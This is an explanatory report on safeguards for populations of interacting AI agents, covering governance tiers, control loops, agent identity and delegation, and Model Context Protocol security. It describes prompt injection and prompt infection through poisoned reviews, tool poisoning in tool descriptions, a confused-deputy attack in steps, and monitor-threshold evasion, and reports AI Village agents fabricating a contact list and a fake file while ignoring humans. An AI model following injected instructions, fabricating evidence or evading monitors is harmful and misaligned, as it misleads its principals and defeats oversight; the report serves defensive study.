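# Ecosystem-level safeguards for populations of interacting AI agents

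## What an agent ecosystem is and why safeguards are placed on it

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model repeatedly plans, acts through tools and observes the result. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents together with the tools, services, protocols and platforms through which they affect one another. Most safety work focuses on individual agents. Developers test the model before release, filter its output and train it to refuse harmful requests. Ecosystem-level safeguards act on the population and the infrastructure that connects it. They include verifiable agent identities, security provisions in agent protocols, caps on activity, traffic monitoring, automatic halts and the isolation of compromised agents.

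### A purchase involving three agents

Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a specification and a budget for buying server hardware. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The purchasing agent hands the market research to a search agent, which uses its tools to query price databases and read reviews, and returns a shortlist. The purchasing agent then negotiates price and delivery with a supplier's agent, whose principal is the supplier. Each agent also has an operator, whoever runs it, as does the marketplace where the two sides meet. The company's permission to act passes to the purchasing agent and then to the search agent, forming a delegation chain.

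These agents affect one another through messages and other channels. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, counts any channel of influence as a link between agents, including a file that both can read and write. Two open standards give many such links a common form. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents discover one another, delegate tasks and return results.

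Parts of this purchase already happen. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set parameters, although people still negotiate for the suppliers. But deliberate coordination among agents was rare in the industry consultations that Reid and colleagues held for their mid-2026 snapshot. The exceptions were coding tools that start worker agents for parallel subtasks, and office assistants that encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases. A company can also end up with a multi-agent system without building one, because a service agent designed for human customers becomes part of such a system when a customer sends an agent instead.

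### Why safe agents can form an unsafe population

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls the usual safety methods "pointwise" because they govern how one model instance responds to one input, but not how several instances behave together. They rely on the assumption that a system made of safe parts will itself be safe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formally proves that this assumption is false. In its model, a system becomes unsafe when it calls a dangerous program. An agent is safe in isolation if it is safe on every input when it runs alone. A property is compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents does. Safety is not compositional, because some pairs of agents are safe in isolation but unsafe together. For example, one agent might call the dangerous program only after another agent sends it a particular number, and the other agent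 might do nothing except send that number. Neither agent calls the program when it runs alone, but the first does when they run together.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the whole system as one larger agent, but the number of steps to observe can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If N steps are enough to determine whether one bounded agent is safe, the worst-case bound for n agents is N<sup>n</sup> steps. A thousand steps for one agent become a million for two and 10<sup>30</sup> for ten. The proof shows only that unsafe combinations exist, and how often they occur in practice has to be measured empirically.

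Tests on actual models suggest that the way agents are organised can affect how safely they behave. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes tests of six frontier language models in a hierarchy where one agent delegates work to another. Models that refused harmful requests when asked directly did not carry that behaviour over into the hierarchy, and some of the failures ended in malicious tool calls that only the test sandbox kept from doing damage. The order in which agents speak can matter too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports large swings in outcomes when only the sequence of roles changed and every agent had the same normative instructions. An attacker can also exploit the division of labour. Srivastav and Zhang, cited in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), found that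 splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking subtasks makes an attack more likely to succeed.

Four causes recur in population-level failures: shared resources, feedback loops, spreading instructions and correlated choices.

Agents that draw on the same limited resource can exhaust it even though each behaves sensibly. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. No agent gains by saving credits, so the pool runs out long before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. Simulated populations of language-model agents have exhausted renewable stocks in the same way. A single organisation achieves little by restraining its own agents, since less careful agents take whatever they leave, so an effective limit has to come from whoever controls the resource.

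Feedback loops arise when agents' output becomes their later input. A well-documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a name suggesting it was an export of the list, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents each searched for more than eight hours over four days, while humans repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. The error spread through the shared file system, so no agent had to persuade another.

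Instructions can spread between agents, just as errors can. A prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. In the purchase, an attacker might hide such text in a product review. The search agent reads the review and repeats the text in its summary, so the purchasing agent receives it from a source it trusts. If the text also makes each receiving agent pass it on, it is a prompt infection, which researchers have reproduced in experiments. A risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite counted 506 injection attempts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each organisation along an injection's path may notice only a small anomaly, such as one unexpected call to a service.

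Finally, agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes. If a supplier cuts its price slightly, thousands of purchasing agents may switch to it within moments, then all leave when it raises its price in response to the surge. Correlated errors also weaken the common practice of having agents check one another's work. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Those were different models, so copies of a single model should give the same wrong answer at least as often. Mixing models helps somewhat, but the AI Village agents were already running on different models when they went looking for the list.

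### The three governance tiers

Whether anyone can act on these causes depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. The purchase fits this tier if the "supplier" is the company's own warehouse and the company runs all three agents. The company then knows where each agent came from, can read every log and can withdraw any permission. But a division or even a team can count as a separate governing authority, so a warehouse with its own rules and profit target may fall outside this tier even if the company owns it.

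In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and follow rules that they write themselves or accept from a mediating platform. Here the company buys from an outside supplier on a marketplace whose terms bind both. Neither has unilateral control, so mistakes can be harder to undo. In an example from the Gradient Institute report, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit in its own systems. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Within one organisation a manager could cancel the order, but this buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

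An open environment has no common authority. The purchasing agent finds the supplier's agent on the public internet, and nobody vouches for either. It may also pick up a product-comparison tool from a public directory. If that tool skews its comparisons or copies the data passing through it, there may be no review board to remove it and nowhere to complain. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. A company operating here can restrict its agent to a narrow set of actions, or adopt voluntary standards and deal with other agents that do the same.

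An organisation enters a tier through its decisions about how to deploy its agents, regardless of their technical ability. It can also enter one without realising it. If the supplier's agent sends a link to an outside chat service and the purchasing agent follows it, the negotiation moves outside the marketplace and is no longer covered by its logs and rules.

### Four layers of defence

The broadest proposal for safeguarding such populations is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. It starts from what it calls the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task humans routinely perform, might first appear as a network of more limited agents with complementary skills. In that case, no developer would have a single finished system to test before release. The framework is meant for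 that future network, but many of its measures also apply to more ordinary failures, such as collusion between pricing agents.

The framework places agents in a controlled market with four layers of defence. It uses circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. (A training technique for individual models has the same name.) The last column shows how each layer applies to the purchase.

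| Layer | Function | Measures proposed | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Sets the rules and limits under which agents transact | Gated inputs and outputs, identities tied to legal owners, access by role, charges for costs imposed on others, circuit breakers | The marketplace admits only agents with a verified owner |
| Baseline agent safety | Sets minimum standards for each agent, before entry and afterwards | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a sandbox for each agent, alignment of the individual model | The supplier's agent needs a current safety certificate |
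| Monitoring and oversight | Detects failures that the rules did not anticipate | Live risk indicators, trained human overseers, simulated attacks, forensic tools | The marketplace detects that several sellers' agents are raising prices in step |
| Regulation | Supplies outside authority and accountability | Liability rules, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international coordination | Liability rules determine who pays for an unauthorised order |

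Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any single measure to be enough. Layered safeguards reinforce one another to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If an attack defeats an agent's own defences, for example, a spending limit that does not depend on those defences should still apply.

They argue for working at this level because a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Aligning one very capable model means shaping an internal process that its developers cannot fully inspect. When a group of agents does the same work, part of that process takes place outside the models, in messages, payments and tool calls that an operator can record, charge for, delay or refuse.

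The argument is plausible, but no experiment supports it, and it depends on the interactions being visible and readable. This condition is best met under singular governance. Elsewhere, Reid and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. Sellers' agents can settle on high prices just by observing one another, which leaves no conversation to inspect. Messages between agents can drift into compressed forms that people cannot read. In an open environment, no platform sits between the parties to record their interactions.

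Tomašev and colleagues describe what they call the leakage problem. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so is also a possible path for harm. A purchasing agent with no outside connections would be safe but could not buy anything. They recommend a permeable sandbox, in which the operator defines, monitors and gates every channel, and a human approves consequential actions before they take effect. A capable system could still manipulate the human reviewers or produce more requests than they can examine. Anyone who captured the central infrastructure could also disable the safeguards or turn them against the participants. They acknowledge that many of the measures remain undeveloped in practice and suggest starting with narrow, controllable uses.

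### The control loop

The measures that act on running agents form a loop of six steps: identify, limit, observe, halt, isolate and restore. The purchase example shows how these steps connect if we assume the search agent has just read the poisoned review.

1. **Identify.** Each agent carries an identifier that others cannot forge, tied to a verified owner. Agents that other agents create need one too.
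2. **Limit.** The search agent's registered role lets it read prices but not make payments. A rate limit caps how many actions it may take in a given time.
3. **Observe.** The operator watches for signs such as a sudden rise in traffic between agents. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact thresholds secret, since agents may otherwise learn to stay just below them.
4. **Halt.** When an indicator crosses its threshold, a circuit breaker responds in stages. It might first raise the cost of transactions for the fastest-moving agents, and at the extreme it pauses all non-essential activity.
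5. **Isolate.** Quarantine cuts the search agent off from other agents, tools and credentials, and keeps its state for examination.
6. **Restore.** Activity resumes once investigators have classified the problem and contained it. Operators can return affected agents to an earlier checkpoint, and what they learn from the logs leads to new limits and revoked identities.

Each step depends on those before it. An operator who stops the purchasing agent without a record of the agents it started may leave the search agent running unsupervised. Quarantine achieves little if the suspect agent can return under a new identity, and an observer who cannot tell agents apart cannot identify which one to stop. Restoration is limited to the operator's own systems, because a checkpoint covers nothing else, and better engineering will not change this. If the supplier has already shipped the hardware, or its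 agent has received confidential data, the company must rely on the supplier's cooperation, the contract or the courts, all of which work far more slowly than the agents did.

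## Identifying agents and recording who delegated what

A marketplace operator can cap each agent at 100 price queries a minute only if it can tell which queries come from the same agent. To penalise whoever broke a rule, it also has to know on whose behalf the agent acted. Limits, sanctions and quarantine therefore all need a stable way to identify each agent and whom it acts for.

It is often unclear which agent acted or who authorised it. An agent that shops for a customer may sign in with the customer's password and one-time code. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) explains that this looks like an ordinary human login to the website. If an order goes wrong, the logs attribute it to the customer. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that 23 per cent of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven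 traffic. In larger systems, so many agents contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one party responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands".

### What an identifier can refer to

"Which agent?" can mean four different things, and each safeguard needs a different one.

| Identity | In the purchase | Use | Weakness on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind the search agent | Finding every agent that shares a newly discovered flaw | Thousands of unrelated agents may run the same model |
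| Running instance | The copy of the search agent working on this order | Isolating one compromised agent | An operator can start a replacement in seconds |
| Operator | The firm that hosts the search agent | Reaching someone who can repair it or shut it down | One operator may serve thousands of customers |
| Principal | The company buying the servers | Checking authority and assigning costs | One principal may use agents from several operators |

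*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving identifiers to instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, and linking them to information about the system. Someone dealing with an agent could look up its safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut it down. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where an ID identifies a particular aircraft and gives access to information about its type. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where a system can have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

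In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues made this idea part of a wider programme. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that mediate their interactions and their effects on the world. It should attribute actions to agents and people, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm. Attribution includes identity binding, which ties an agent to a legal person, and certification, which lets others check claims about how the agent behaves. Both papers offer designs and open questions rather than experimental results.

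### How an agent proves that it has permission

Knowing the principal's name is of little use unless the agent can prove that the principal authorised it. Authenticated delegation provides this proof by combining existing techniques.

Each agent has two mathematically linked keys, a private key *sk* that it keeps secret and a public key *pk* that it shares freely. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. The agent uses its private key to compute a digital signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. If someone changes an amount in the message from $10,000 to $20,000 after the agent signs it, the check fails.

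A valid signature does not show who holds the key. Somebody has to vouch for the link between the key and a name, for instance through a marketplace's register, a file on the operator's website or a signed A2A agent card.

Agents commonly get permission through OAuth, a standard that lets an application access a user's account without learning the password. In the purchase, a procurement manager signs in on the supplier's page and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The supplier's authorisation server then issues the purchasing agent an access token, which the agent attaches to its requests. The token is often a short signed text that lists the account, the scopes, the service that may accept it and an expiry time.

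An ordinary access token works for anyone who copies it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to the agent's public key, so each request also needs a fresh signature from the matching private key. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces broad scopes with detailed limits. Help Net Security describes a shopping agent that can browse a catalogue and place orders but cannot access account settings or payment methods.

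The service can ask the principal directly to approve consequential actions. For example, an agent that finds a flight overnight might hold the fare until the customer approves the purchase by phone in the morning. The approval request would show the airline, the times and the total. It must go through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with, or the agent could approve its own purchase.

*PACT* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, argues that existing specifications meet these needs only separately. The proposal would combine direct human consent with proof that a request comes from a specific running agent, not just from the application that launched it. The service would learn who acted without receiving an identifier that others could use to track that person across services.

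When an agent delegates to another, it should pass on only permissions it has itself. If *P*<sub>k</sub> is the set of actions allowed after hop *k*, this means *P*<sub>k</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>k−1</sub>. One way to enforce this is OAuth's Token Exchange, in which an agent trades its token at the authorisation server for a narrower one meant for the next agent. The server can refuse excessive requests and log every exchange, but every party has to trust it and be able to reach it.

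Alternatively, each agent can sign the next permission itself. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a hierarchy of signed mandates that begins with a human principal and needs no central registry. This suits parties with no common authority, but it makes mandates harder to withdraw because there is no single place where everyone checks whether they are still valid.

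### A chain of three agents

Suppose the search agent hands part of its work to a third agent, a retrieval agent that reads a subscription price database. With a signed record at every hop, the chain looks like this:

| Hop | Signer | Recipient | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company | Purchasing agent | Research prices and order servers for up to $20,000 | Friday |
| 2 | Purchasing agent | Search agent | Read prices and reviews | Today at 18:00 |
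| 3 | Search agent | Retrieval agent | Read prices in one database | In ten minutes |

Each record contains the recipient's public key and a fingerprint of the previous record. When the retrieval agent sends a query, the database checks that its signature matches the key in the third record. It then works backwards, confirming that the recipient of each record signed the next one, that no permission exceeds the one before it, and that nothing has expired. If all the checks pass, the database can trace the query to the company through every agent involved.

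Suppose the purchasing agent skips the second record and gives the search agent a copy of its own token. The search agent only needs to read prices, but with that token it can also order $20,000 worth of servers. If a poisoned review leads it to buy from an attacker's shop, the log shows a within-budget order from the purchasing agent.

The error also affects later delegations. When the search agent exchanges the copied token for one that the retrieval agent can use, the server records the retrieval agent as working directly for the purchasing agent. Every signature is valid, so the database cannot detect that the search agent is missing from the record. An operator who discovers the misuse also cannot cut off only the search agent, because revoking the shared token stops the purchasing agent too.

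If a token is tied to the purchasing agent's private key, the search agent cannot use a copy of the token because it does not have the key. This protection fails if the purchasing agent shares the key or signs whatever the search agent sends it. Protocol rules can cover part of this gap. For example, MCP forbids servers to pass a client's token on to other services.

Even a complete chain would not stop the poisoned review. A search agent that follows the attacker's instructions still signs with its own valid key, and the signature shows only that the request came from that agent. The chain does limit the damage, since an agent with read-only permission cannot place an order, and it shows investigators where to look. The Token Exchange standard separates these two uses. A token may list earlier agents in the chain, but services must base access decisions on the current agent and treat the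 earlier ones only as information.

### When one party has many identities

Signatures can show that two requests came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different parties. Anyone can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second, so one party can pose as many. This is called a Sybil attack, a term introduced in John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). If each identity is limited to 100 queries a minute, a buyer with 50 identities can make 5,000. A seller's agents can praise one another, and an expelled agent can return under a new key. Douceur showed that without a central authority vouching for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

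When a single organisation governs the system, the problem is small because that organisation issues all the keys. A shared marketplace can defend itself mainly by verifying legal owners, tracking reputations or demanding deposits.

If every key is tied to a verified company or person, the marketplace can apply its limits and bans per owner, so an owner with fifty keys still gets one quota. A newcomer with the right documents can trade immediately. A hobbyist, or a firm from a country whose company register the marketplace cannot check, may be unable to join. Verifying each owner costs money. A determined attacker can still register shell companies, but has to pay for each extra identity.

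The loss of privacy depends on who learns the owner's identity. Many shopping agents run in cloud browsers, which fraud filters mistake for malicious bots, so legitimate orders fail. To address this, the fraud-prevention company Sardine has proposed a protocol that passes a customer's device identifier and internet address to the merchant, according to The Paypers' *Sardine launches Know Your Human protocol for AI agents*. This data can also help the merchant track the customer.

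A less revealing option is to give each company a different pseudonym for the same person. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software that does this for the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard led by Meta and the customer-service AI company Sierra. Each company can recognise a returning customer without learning who that person is elsewhere. This also weakens sanctions, because a ban at one company does not apply at others unless whoever issued the pseudonyms links the ones belonging to that customer.

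An agent can build a reputation without being linked to a legal name. Peter Horadan, chief executive of the identity company Vouched, argues in Biometric Update's *A world of powerful AI Agents needs new identity framework* for collecting feedback on agents much as review sites do for restaurants. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they put newcomers at a serious disadvantage. If identities are free, an agent with a bad record can discard its identity and start again, so a platform has to treat every newcomer with suspicion. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that this distrust is largely unavoidable while names are free.

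A useful reputation also requires a long history under one recognisable key, and that history can reveal what a principal buys and from whom. With AI agents, an operator can also suddenly replace the model behind a trusted key, and the new model then carries ratings based on the old model's behaviour.

Requiring a deposit for each identity makes identities expensive without revealing their owners. Suppose an agent can gain *g* by cheating once, and the marketplace catches it with probability *p* and keeps its deposit *D*. The expected profit from cheating is *g* − *pD*, so the deposit deters a profit-seeking cheat only if *D* > *g*/*p*. With a gain of $500 and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the deposit has to exceed $5,000. At 5 per cent interest, an honest participant loses about $250 a year in interest, while someone who wants a thousand identities has to tie up $5 million.

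Requiring a deposit lets newcomers with money start at once, but not those without it, and a rich attacker may consider the cost acceptable. Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. A marketplace that keeps forfeited deposits has an incentive to find fault, so the scheme needs an independent way to settle disputes. *Autonomous Economic Agent Protocol* (Duris, 2026), a draft specification, combines agent identity with performance-based reputation, money held against liabilities and automated dispute resolution.

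A federated marketplace could mix these defences, for example by verifying the owners behind large orders and accepting a deposit for small ones. In an open environment, nobody can impose any defence on everyone, so each company has to set its own conditions for dealing with strangers.

### Identity schemes in use by late 2026

The most visible deployments of agent identification are in online shopping and customer service, where businesses have a commercial reason to distinguish a customer's agent from a hostile bot. These deployments address different parts of the question of which agent is acting and for whom.

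Web Bot Auth, under development at the IETF, identifies an agent's operator. The operator publishes its public keys at a known address on its website, and its agent signs each web request. The receiving site fetches the key and checks the signature. The signature is much harder to fake than the name a browser or bot sends, but it does not show which customer sent the agent or what the customer approved.

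Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and released it in October 2025. The protocol is based on the same kind of signature. From a signed message, a merchant can learn that an approved agent intends to look at or buy a specific product, whether the customer already has an account or has dealt with the merchant before, and how the customer will pay. The initial specifications apply to Visa's own network, so Visa itself vouches for agents. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) distinguishes this proof of an agent's identity from the Personal Agent Protocol, which addresses whether and how far a customer has allowed the agent to use an account.

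The Paypers describes three original levels of access in the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. A guest agent can check whether a product is available or ask about returns. After the customer signs in, the agent gets either read-only access to the account or write access, which also lets it make changes.

To connect, the agent reads `poppy.json`, a file on the company's website that lists the available services and permissions. The customer normally signs in on the company's page, and the agent receives access that either side can revoke. According to the Personal Agent Protocol website, companies can also let the agent sign in with the customer's email and password. This brings back part of the original problem, because the agent then handles the password.

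Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol on 6 October 2026, and Sierra published a draft specification three days later. Version 1.0 followed on 13 November, according to Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on a Korean developer forum. Its example file no longer has only read and write permissions. A company can define its own permissions, such as viewing orders, changing orders or editing saved addresses, and mark which ones allow irreversible changes.

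Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse, Meta's personal agent, looks for one on every site it visits. More than 100 organisations have joined as design partners, but partners do not necessarily have a working system. Synchrony, a consumer finance company that Sierra lists as an adopter, was still exploring how to use Poppy. When Park checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four still had files in version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only the new version could not have used them.

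Signed approvals and payments tied to them are still on the protocol's roadmap. The protocol also covers only the link between a personal agent and a company, which is one hop in a delegation chain. Some large companies have refused such access. Help Net Security reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 and that in October JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts.

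Other products improve individual steps. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes a product from the password manager 1Password that enters a password into a web page after the user approves, without showing the password to Anthropic's Claude. The website still receives the customer's own login. Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company, instead issues digital credentials that show which user authorised an agent and what authority the user gave it.

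These deployments show that companies can build and adopt identity schemes, but the adoption figures come mostly from companies promoting the schemes, and none measures whether identified agents cause less harm. Schemes for tracking delegation chains across several organisations are less developed. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

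## Safety provisions in the Model Context Protocol

Agents from many companies reach their tools through MCP, so a rule in its specification can affect all of them at once. Anthropic created the protocol in late 2024 and donated it a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date. *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by MCP's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), reported almost half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with the protocol. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

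In the specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The words carry these meanings only when capitalised. A server that ignores a MUST can still exchange valid messages, so even the mandatory rules depend on developers choosing to follow them.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat program or a code editor. Servers offer tools and data. The host creates one client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with its own server. In the purchase, the search agent's host might run one client for a price database and another for a review site.

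The Model Context Protocol documentation puts the host in charge of security, including deciding which connections to allow and enforcing consent. Under the protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The review site therefore receives the agent's query but not the company's budget, unless the agent includes it.

Despite this separation, everything the servers return ends up in the model's context, so a poisoned review can still influence what the agent sends to the price database.

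### One tool call from discovery to result

Suppose the search agent looks up the price of a particular machine. The table lists the main safety rules for that call, taken from two parts of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Step | Mandatory | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, if the server uses it | The client names the server its token is for. The server rejects tokens meant for others and never forwards the client's token. | Tokens expire quickly. |
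| Discovery | The client treats annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server. | The host shows the user which tools the model can use. The server announces changes to its list. |
| Selection | None | A person can refuse any call, sees the inputs first and confirms sensitive operations. |
| Call | The server validates inputs, controls access and limits the rate of calls. | The client sets a time limit and logs the call. |
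| Result | The server sanitises its output. | The client validates the result before the model reads it. |

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) confirms that this is still the case after the July release. The specification recommends its OAuth rules for servers that support authorisation over the web. A local server, which runs on the user's own machine, should instead take its credentials from its environment.

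If a server uses tokens, each token works only at that server. If the price database's server needs data from a manufacturer, it has to get a separate token from the manufacturer's authorisation server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for banning servers from forwarding the client's token instead. Callers could bypass rate limits and monitoring that depend on whom a token is for. The manufacturer's logs could show a request as coming from the wrong party, and someone with a stolen token could use the server to extract data.

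*MCP's Identity Crisis* (2025) objected that an earlier version of the specification banned forwarding without standardising an alternative, so even official implementations could not follow the advice. The current version at least names an alternative, in which the server acts as an OAuth client of the other service.

The same best-practice guide recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more as the agent needs them. But when a server does not specify which permissions an operation requires, clients fall back to requesting every permission it lists. An agent that only needs prices may also request permission to place orders. The guide's reason for this fallback is that a general-purpose client lacks enough information about each service to choose, so the user and the authorisation server should decide.

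A client discovers tools by sending a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and input format, and sometimes annotations, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. The server may tailor this list to the caller's permissions, so an agent that cannot place orders need not see the ordering tool.

The model then picks a tool, and parts of the specification differ on whether a person must approve the choice. The rules on tools state only that someone SHOULD be able to refuse. Lossless Group quotes the previous version's overview as stating that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and a July 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol overview also states that users must consent to all operations. In both, "must" is in lower case and therefore not binding, so a host can let its agent run overnight without approvals and still conform.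 Requiring approval for every call would not necessarily be safer, since a person facing thousands of price queries would probably stop reading them.

The client now sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and its arguments, here a product number. Input validation matters because a poorly written server might insert this text directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) cites a study that found 19 related flaws that let outsiders run code in 11 agent frameworks.

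Over the web, the client must also copy the tool's name into a header, a label outside the message body. A gateway, which sits between the client and the server, can then count or block calls without opening each message. The server rejects any request whose header and body disagree, according to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*. This prevents a caller from getting an order past the gateway by labelling it a price query. Requests can also carry the client's name and version, but the client supplies these itself, so they do not prove its identity.

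Finally, the server returns the price. If the tool has declared an output format, the server must follow it and the client should check that it did. This check catches a missing price or a word where a number belongs, but not a poisoned review, because the attacker's instructions are valid text.

Most of the mandatory duties during the call and the result fall on the server. These duties protect an honest server from bad callers but do little when the server itself is malicious. Protection then depends on the client and the host, whose duties at those steps are nearly all advisory.

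### Attacks that the rules address

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes instructions for the model into a tool's description on a malicious server. The description of a price-lookup tool might include an instruction to read the company's supplier contract first and put its text in the query. The model reads this prompt injection while choosing a tool, so the attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. One server's description can also change how the agent uses another server's tools. A user who sees only the tool's name in the approval window will not see the injected instructions.

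The mandatory rule on untrusted information covers annotations, and the previous version's overview applied the same caution to descriptions of tool behaviour generally. But the model has to read a description to know what the tool does. A host can still refuse servers it does not trust, show users the full description, or keep confidential files away from an agent connected to an unvetted server.

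A tool can also change after the user approves it. *Why MCP security is different* points out that whoever runs a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions at any time. A local server changes only when the user installs an update, which gives them a chance to inspect it, though few do. Servers should announce changes to their tool lists, but an attacker can choose not to. The rules on tools do not require the client to ask for approval again, whether or not the server announces the change.

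Some attacks exploit a server that is honest but careless. Suppose a server connects many clients to an outside service, and the service sees them all as one application. The attack then works as follows:

1. An employee approves the application once, and the service stores a cookie to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the server and sends the employee a link.
3. The employee clicks it. The service finds the cookie, skips its consent screen and sends an authorisation code to the attacker.
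4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can now use the service as the employee.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because the server uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. To prevent it, the server must record which clients each user has approved and ask the user to approve any new one.

Local servers carry a more direct risk because they run as programs with the same privileges as the client. A host that offers one-click installation must show the complete command and get the user's approval before running it. Restricting the program's access to files and the network is only recommended, though it would also protect users who cannot interpret the command.

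The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports that MCP and agent deployments have already had several critical vulnerabilities and incidents such as data leaks.

### Pinning, signing and registries

Pinning keeps a tool at the version the user approved. For a local server, the host can install one exact version of the package and refuse updates until someone reviews them. For a remote server, the client can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and input format, then check the tools against it every time it fetches the list. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes such a comparison for tool schemas, which define the input format, and classifies changes by severity.

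Pinning works less well for remote servers, because the client never sees the code behind the tool. An operator can start copying every query to a third party without changing the tool's description, so the fingerprint still matches.

Signing protects messages and packages from tampering. Microsoft's gateway signs messages with a secret key that both ends share, so the recipient can detect altered or resent messages. Software publishers can also sign their packages to show who released them. As with the delegation records, a valid signature shows where something came from but not whether it is safe.

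Registries help users find servers and can refuse to list bad ones. The MCP project runs an official registry, and the Model Context Protocol documentation includes its moderation policy, publisher authentication procedure and versioning rules. If moderators remove a malicious server, new users no longer find it there, but hosts that already use it still have its address or an installed copy, and other directories may still list it. A review at publication also cannot cover changes that the operator of a remote server makes later.

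### What researchers found on deployed servers

Three measurement studies indicate how far deployed servers meet these rules. The largest test of authentication is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026). It identified 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55 per cent exposed their tools without any authentication.

Authorisation is optional, and a server that searches public documentation may not need it, so a missing login is not always a flaw. Flaws in servers that did use OAuth are harder to excuse. The researchers were able to test 119 of these servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register automatically, affected 96.6 per cent of them.

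The July release addresses part of this problem. It deprecates dynamic registration in favour of a document that each client's developer publishes at a web address (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Servers can still support the old method for compatibility, and deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months. However, under the new method, a program on the user's machine can present a legitimate client's document as its own, and the approval screen then shows the legitimate client's name.

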